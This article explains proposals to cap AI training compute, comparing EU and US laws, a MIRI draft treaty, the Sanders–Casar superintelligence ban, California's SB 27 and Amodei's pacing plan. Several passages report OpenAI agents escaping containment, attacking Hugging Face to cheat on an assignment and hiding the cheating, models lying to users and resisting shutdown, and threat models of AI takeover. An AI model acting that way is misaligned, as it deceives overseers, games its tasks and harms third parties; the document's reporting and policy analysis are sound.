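# Banning the Training of Larger AI Models as a Safety Measure

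## What "larger" means: training compute and the laws that already count it

A ban on training larger AI models is a proposed safety law that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators support it because they think AI is gaining abilities faster than people are learning to make those abilities safe. They think a government could intervene at the training run, which is large and expensive. Many opponents would regulate how people use the finished systems instead of limiting their size. The European Union and several US states already measure size by counting the arithmetic that goes into training a model. They impose duties on the developers of the largest models, but none of these laws stops a developer from training an even larger one.

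### How developers train a model

A modern AI model consists of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, and the model produces gibberish until training adjusts them. A computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with the next batch. For a language model, the data are mostly text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). A training run is this whole process from beginning to end. For the largest models, it takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

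Developers train a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, it has to learn some chemistry. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, another later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a proof or fixing software, and it receives a reward for good results, which strengthens whatever led to them.

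Pretraining used to take nearly all of the computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of the pretraining total in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission with the same main title, reported that about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to the stages after pretraining. They added that they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. So it matters whether a law counts these later stages or only pretraining.

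### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, in which case the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

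For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a plain origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 more. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

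C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A single A100 at full speed would need more than six centuries to do this, and about 33,000 of them would need a week. A real training run would take longer because its chips never reach their rated speed.

Three thresholds recur in the policy debate: 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Each is ten times the one before. The example uses about six times the first, which some proposed bans would set as their limit. It reaches 63% of the second, the EU's threshold for its most demanding duties, and only about a sixteenth of the third, the usual American threshold. Because the formula multiplies N by D, raising both increases compute quickly. Four times the parameters and four times the text would take sixteen times the compute, bringing the example to almost exactly 10^26.

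For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N in this estimate should count only the active ones. Reinforcement learning needs separate accounting because the model must generate many attempts before it can learn from them. An auditor can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity that the run used. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to require both figures because a wide gap between them may indicate a false report.

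Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the first part of the calculation, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes around 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, some 45 billion times less than the training did. But popular models produce a great many answers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary use does not count as training compute, so a legal limit on training would not by itself stop existing models from running.

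### What compute predicts

Researchers grade pretraining by loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It falls smoothly as compute grows, provided the developer increases parameters and data in step, and the formulas that describe this fall are called scaling laws. Erben and colleagues show that larger runs reached lower loss across 231 language models. The curve flattens, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times more compute than the last. But the curve is regular enough that a developer can train a few small models, extend it, and forecast a large model's loss before training it.

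Scaling laws forecast a large model's prediction error, but not what it will be able to do. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance rose well above chance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this case and the dispute over it. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a test with partial credit for nearly right answers would show steady progress. The paper replies that all-or-nothing scoring often matches what people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right, but it doesn't make the jumps easier to forecast. Erben and colleagues find that compute helps to predict average scores over many tasks but is unreliable for any single one. A FLOP threshold therefore limits prediction error fairly well,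 but limits any particular dangerous ability much more loosely.

### Why lawmakers count it anyway

Laws count training compute in large part because it can be estimated before training starts. A developer has to book the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large a run will be. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and an outsider such as the cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Since large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, at least while methods stay the same.

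Heim and Koessler treat compute as a first filter, not a measure of danger. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do then determine which precautions they need. Some very large models may be harmless and some small ones may not be, and better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his warning: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

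### The laws in force and in draft

The EU's AI Act follows that pattern. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and its developer must document it. The more important threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

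The developer must estimate the total training compute before pretraining begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It may then argue that its model is an exception, and training continues in the meantime. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same class.

The rules for general-purpose models, including these duties, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

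In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies training, or planning to train, a model above that threshold had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. According to CSIS, the federal order that followed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

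California's SB 53 uses the compute threshold from Biden's revoked executive order. The law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new one and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. From January 2027, a state department will review the definitions every year.

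SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KPMG, New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026 that adds yearly outside audits. A bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25. The true figures are probably higher, since most leading companies publish little about their training. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold about every twenty months. In 2025, Erben and colleagues thought the EU's threshold already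 covered too many older models of little concern, and advised the Commission to raise it to 10^26.

The strictest American text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is still a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would require the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

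California may go further than any of these. The Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) presents recommendations for independent testing during and after training, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The last power would be a real prohibition, but on a way of developing AI rather than an amount of compute. The legislature has not yet granted it.

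### Duty threshold and compute cap

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold so far. To sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and address the risks it finds. In California, it must publish its reports and disclose incidents. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would have to give government testers access to the model before releasing it. All three let the company train the model. Their thresholds are duty thresholds, which determine what a company must do if it carries out a large training run. A compute cap at 10^26 FLOP would prohibit the run, however careful the company was and whatever its tests might have shown.

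The same compute threshold therefore has greater consequences as a cap than as a trigger for legal duties. A developer whose harmless model crosses a duty threshold loses some time and money on assessments, whereas a cap would stop the model from being trained, and nobody would learn that it was harmless. But a duty threshold allows a dangerous model to be trained before anyone can test it, and supporters of a cap think that may already be too late. Heim and Koessler would accept precautions triggered by compute alone if regulators can lift them when they turn out to be unnecessary. To justify lifting a cap, regulators would need evidence from somewhere other than the forbidden model.

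## What the proposals would forbid

The campaign for a legal limit on training began in March 2023 with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, signed by more than a thousand executives, scientists and engineers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They gave no measure of power, such as a number of operations or a test score, so a company would have had to guess whether the pause applied to its next model.

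A second appeal followed in October 2025. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of other people signed it, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill described below, quote both appeals.

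The letter would have stopped the next round of training for a few months, whatever that training might have produced. The 2025 statement has no end date, but it would allow training until a run threatened to produce superintelligence, and nobody knows how to recognise such a run beforehand. A law based on either appeal would need terms that an inspector can check. Drafters have tried counting the operations in a training run, listing the finished system's abilities, halting data centre construction, and limiting the share of its computing power a company uses for research.

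### Caps on the number of operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would cap training compute. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join.

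Under Article IV, member countries would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the host country would have to notify the treaty's technical body in advance and give its staff access to the training code and data. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing and checked that it used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could still pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

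The upper limit is lower than the training compute of many models already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section's example takes 6.3 × 10^24, so its developer could train it on only about 2.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 15 trillion. The lower limit would affect much smaller training runs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week. An American university would need a Chinese inspector's consent to continue such a run for a second week, and a Chinese university would need an American inspector's consent.

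Article II closes some loopholes in the counting. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training, and so do large automated searches for better settings, if they change the model's parameters. Developers can speed up their chips by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts the operations actually performed or their equivalent in the common 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

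A cap on new models would achieve less if developers could keep improving the old ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from running these models, but they would limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP. This is strict by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put the total for DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues found that about 20% of that model's compute went to the stages after pretraining, which is roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or eight times the limit. The two articles set the limit for each run and contain no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer might try to split the work into several runs, although inspectors could refuse the later ones.

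Lowering the caps would be easier than raising them. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, which would almost always mean lowering it. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so any lasting change would need both governments' agreement. The technical body could also exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24, subject to the same vetoes.

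The treaty would also restrict research, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Article VIII covers new methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue work on controlled topics under observation, but the treaty would ban experiments, funding, teaching and publishing on prohibited ones. Work on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general ability. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable. These restrictions go well beyond a limit on size, since a professor who published a far more efficient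 way to train language models could break the rules without ever training a large one.

The agreement would have no expiry date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and it estimates that this could take decades. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If a country broke the rules, the council could demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the offending project or use military force against its hardware.

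Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They picked 10^24 because they expect models of that size built with 2025 methods to be safe, and because a low cap leaves some margin as methods improve. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

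Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, would set the cap a thousand times higher. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes limiting the total compute behind any AI model's output to 10^27 FLOP, and the compute used to run a model to 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust the caps as needed.

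An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated speed, so Aguirre's second limit, on how fast a system can run, corresponds to about 100,000 of these chips working for a single system. The same chips would need about four months at full speed to reach his training cap. Without the limit on running, a company could run a permitted model ever faster on ever more chips, and no rule about training would apply.

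Aguirre's caps are meant to stop a runaway development towards superintelligence. He calls compute "a somewhat blunt tool" and thinks a cap would have to be quite low to prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society. For systems that combine high ability, high autonomy and great generality, he would also impose strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless, and in some cases personal criminal liability. He expects better algorithms to force the caps down over time or make them largely irrelevant.

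Aguirre's cap is 10^27 FLOP, ten times the level that only three models had passed by CSIS's count. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year, and at that rate runs take about five years to grow from MIRI's cap to Aguirre's. The level of a cap therefore matters more than the decision to have one. MIRI's would stop a developer from repeating the training of models it released in 2025, while Aguirre's would let it train considerably larger ones.

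### A ban on abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas define the forbidden system by what it can do in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate). Lawmakers in Britain have the same aim, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both countries.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition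 is unusually wide because it includes systems that only match humans. Researchers normally call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems well beyond it.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even if only inside the company.

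Apart from this permanent ban, the bill would pause "advanced AI development" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is operating and has made safety rules, with advice from a board of experts. The sponsors' summary doesn't define "advanced", and Casar has said only that the bill would not pause all AI systems. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it to the public. A company that broke the pause or the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

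Critics object that this wording would outlaw AI that people already use. Del Schlangen makes this case in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), relying largely on the sponsors' own words. The sponsors said when they presented the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

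A press release does not settle the meaning of a statute, and parts of the list are open to argument. A court might decide that a system automates "the process" of AI research only if it can do all of it, and that doubling the pace does not "greatly" accelerate it. But the critics need only one trait to fit, and deception is the easiest to show. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their instructions. Scher and colleagues, who favour a ban, report that current models lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The bill's first definition of superintelligence may also fit existing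 systems, since it requires only a broad range of domains, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

The objection is therefore right about the wording, and some of this breadth is probably deliberate. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill's announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the OpenAI incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta as reasons to act. The new department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands, which makes little sense unless some existing systems have such capabilities and would be allowed to remain without them. But under a ban on possession, a company would be breaking the law while it waited for the department to supervise the removal. Congress could solve this by giving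 existing models a grace period or by limiting the offence to new ones.

Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, in which a person consciously ignores a serious risk, as well as intentional ones. An engineer can calculate before training whether a run will exceed a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, but cannot be sure whether the resulting model will deceive people or help to design a weapon. If a company's last model already had one of these traits, its managers could hardly claim to have overlooked the risk in training a stronger one. The safest course would be to stop training general-purpose models, even ones that might have turned out to be permissible.

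The bill is unlikely to pass. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". The sponsors also want the United States to negotiate a worldwide ban, but President Trump repeated at the United Nations that same week that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill for the next Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once and never defines it, according to Reason.

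### Limits on data centres and on speed

In an earlier attempt to slow AI, Sanders introduced the Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. A site would count as an AI data centre if a company used it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts of power and had either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each, features typical of buildings full of AI chips. The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

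The moratorium would last until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from causing job losses and share the wealth it creates with the public. They would also have to give local communities a veto over new data centres, keep electricity bills from rising and rule out subsidies. Most of these conditions concern jobs, energy and local control, so the moratorium could outlast any danger from the models. The bill sets no fine or prison term for violating the moratorium, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

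The moratorium would slow growth in the total supply of computing power without limiting any single run. A company that already owned 100,000 H100s could use them to reach 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap, in about eight months, even at half their rated speed. It could also switch chips from serving customers to training. The bill would therefore mainly restrain companies that plan to grow, and favour those that have already built their data centres.

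California's SB 27 regulates what companies do with the computing power they have. State senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026 as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and want it to pass, though they also criticize it. The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including compute and pay.

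From 1 April 2027, these companies could use only a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now, and it sets no maximum size for a model. Suppose the limit becomes 30%, and a company that can perform 10^28 operations a year has been using 60% of them for research. Its research compute would fall by half, to 3 × 10^27 operations a year. This would slow its research at first, but the company could still do a single training run of 10^27 operations, and doubling its stock of chips would restore its earlier research compute.

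The bill also requires a company to wait before using a new model to advance its own frontier research. For some period after the last change to the parameters of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the company could train and test it further, use it for safety and security work, and sell access to it. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to substantially improve frontier training methods. If the delay were six months, the company's researchers in December could use only models finished by June for this restricted work, while customers could already use the December version. Laws on dangerous products normally protect the customer first, but this delay is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which could make the steps from one model to the next shorter and shorter, and it sets a minimum length for each step.

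Lifland and colleagues like both rules but think the 10^25 threshold could make them ineffective, because companies could do their research with models just below it. They argue that methods are improving so fast that a newly trained small model can probably outperform the older, larger one that the delay would allow. The bill does even less if research with small models is also exempt from the percentage cap. They recommend removing or revising this exemption. The flaw is serious whatever one believes about the future of AI, because the companies most affected by the bill are also the best at making small models perform well.

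Their other main worry is timing, which depends more on their own forecasts. They hope the bill might gain "a year or so", and call even this quite optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gives May 2027 as his median date for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, a month after the rules would begin. His colleagues' median dates fall later that year. If they are right, the bill would come almost too late, but if such systems are further off, the same delay would leave more time to repair its weaknesses.

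Some of those weaknesses concern enforcement. Independent checks on the companies' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit the companies before then. Each company could choose whichever way of counting operations made its research share look smallest. It could also leave research to start-ups, which could use its newest models without delay, and the company might still get the results. Only the state's Attorney General could bring a case, and the penalties would be civil: court orders and fines. For each violation and each day, the fine could be up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety work.

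Some people in the industry support slowing AI without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed first that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with access like an employee's, second that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and third that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei expected the second to need government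 help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the pause requested in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

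His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because its benefits are so large, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. According to Lifland and colleagues, he has also discussed a "waiting period" like the delay in SB 27. Amodei has an obvious interest in rules that leave his company free to train larger models, but a strict speed limit would set back the leading companies, including Anthropic, more than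 anyone else.

### The terms side by side

The table sets out the main terms of each proposal. None of them was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it counts | Where the line lies | Duration | Who can move the line | Penalty | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Operations in a training run | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models; approval needed from 10^22 | Unlimited | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes; its head alone for 30 days in an emergency | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort | Draft by a nonprofit |
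| Aguirre's caps | Operations behind a model's output, and its running speed | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | Open-ended | Governments | Ordinary legal penalties, backed by controls in the chips | Proposal in an online book |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities | Human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, ability to disempower humanity, or any one of six precursor traits | Ban permanent; pause until the new department has made rules | Congress; the new department for development rules after the pause | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison | Bill in Congress; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
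| Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | Sites used for AI "at scale", or above 20 megawatts with specified equipment | Until further laws meet its conditions and end it | Congress | No fine or prison term; inspections and refusal of permits | Bill in Congress; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| California's SB 27 | Share of compute spent on frontier research; time before a model's use in that research | Percentage and delay still blank; covers models above 10^25 FLOP | From 1 April 2027 | State legislature; Office of Emergency Services can add limits from July 2027 | Court orders; daily fines of $1 million or a share of revenue, whichever is greater | Bill introduced in December 2026 |
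| Amodei's pacing plan | Rate of progress in AI abilities | A rate for companies and governments to agree on | While safety work needs time to catch up | Companies and governments together | Left to future legislation | Outline for legislation; Anthropic has adopted some steps voluntarily |

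## The argument for stopping training before it happens

A compute cap forbids a model before anyone can find out whether it would have done harm. Safety law usually works the other way round: a company builds something, somebody tests it, and the state restricts it if the tests go badly. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, think this order is too dangerous for the most capable AI. Their case comes down to five claims:

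1. Further scaling may produce AI systems able to disempower humanity.
2. No known method ensures that such systems will have the aims their developers intend.
3. Harm can begin during training, testing or internal deployment, before any rule on release applies.
4. Some failures would be permanent, so society could not learn from them.
5. Stopping costs less than the risk of going on.

All five have serious critics, and anyone who rejects even one has a reason to reject the cap, though perhaps not a milder restriction.

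### Whether scaling leads to systems that could take control

In five years, AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and many companies openly aim to surpass humans at every cognitive task. If AI takes over AI research, Scher and colleagues think systems far beyond human ability might follow within months or a few years. Such a system could disempower people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build one.

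Since nobody has seen such a system, the evidence consists largely of expert opinion. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One version of a question, answered by 1,321 of them, asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very high probabilities. The wording seems to have mattered little, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5% for similar questions, except for one at 10%. The choice of people matters more, as the median was around 50% among those who attended the public event at Harvard described in the 2026 paper.

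*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted with its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates are 5% and 10%. These experts therefore expect the danger to grow with the abilities that a cap on training is meant to hold back.

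An MIT panel of 272 experts gave much higher figures in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel defined a catastrophe as a loss above $100 billion, a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very bad cyberattack would qualify even if no AI system took power from people.

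Many researchers have more ordinary worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, while 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking scientists for a probability of extinction, because the question hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. They also cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. If that majority is right, a cap on scale would guard against an outcome that scaling was unlikely to produce anyway.

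These surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. The least concerned experts knew the least about such concepts. This doesn't show that they are wrong, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to study it.

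Expert opinion can also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was near. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws and used them to break into Hugging Face, in what OpenAI (2026) called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The incident is a reason to give less weight to older doubts about how far current methods can go, although one incident cannot refute a forecast. The surveys support at least a few per cent probability that scaling will produce dangerous systems, which is enough for the claim that it *may* do so. Whether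 that probability justifies a ban depends on the ban's disadvantages.

### Whether developers can give AI the intended aims

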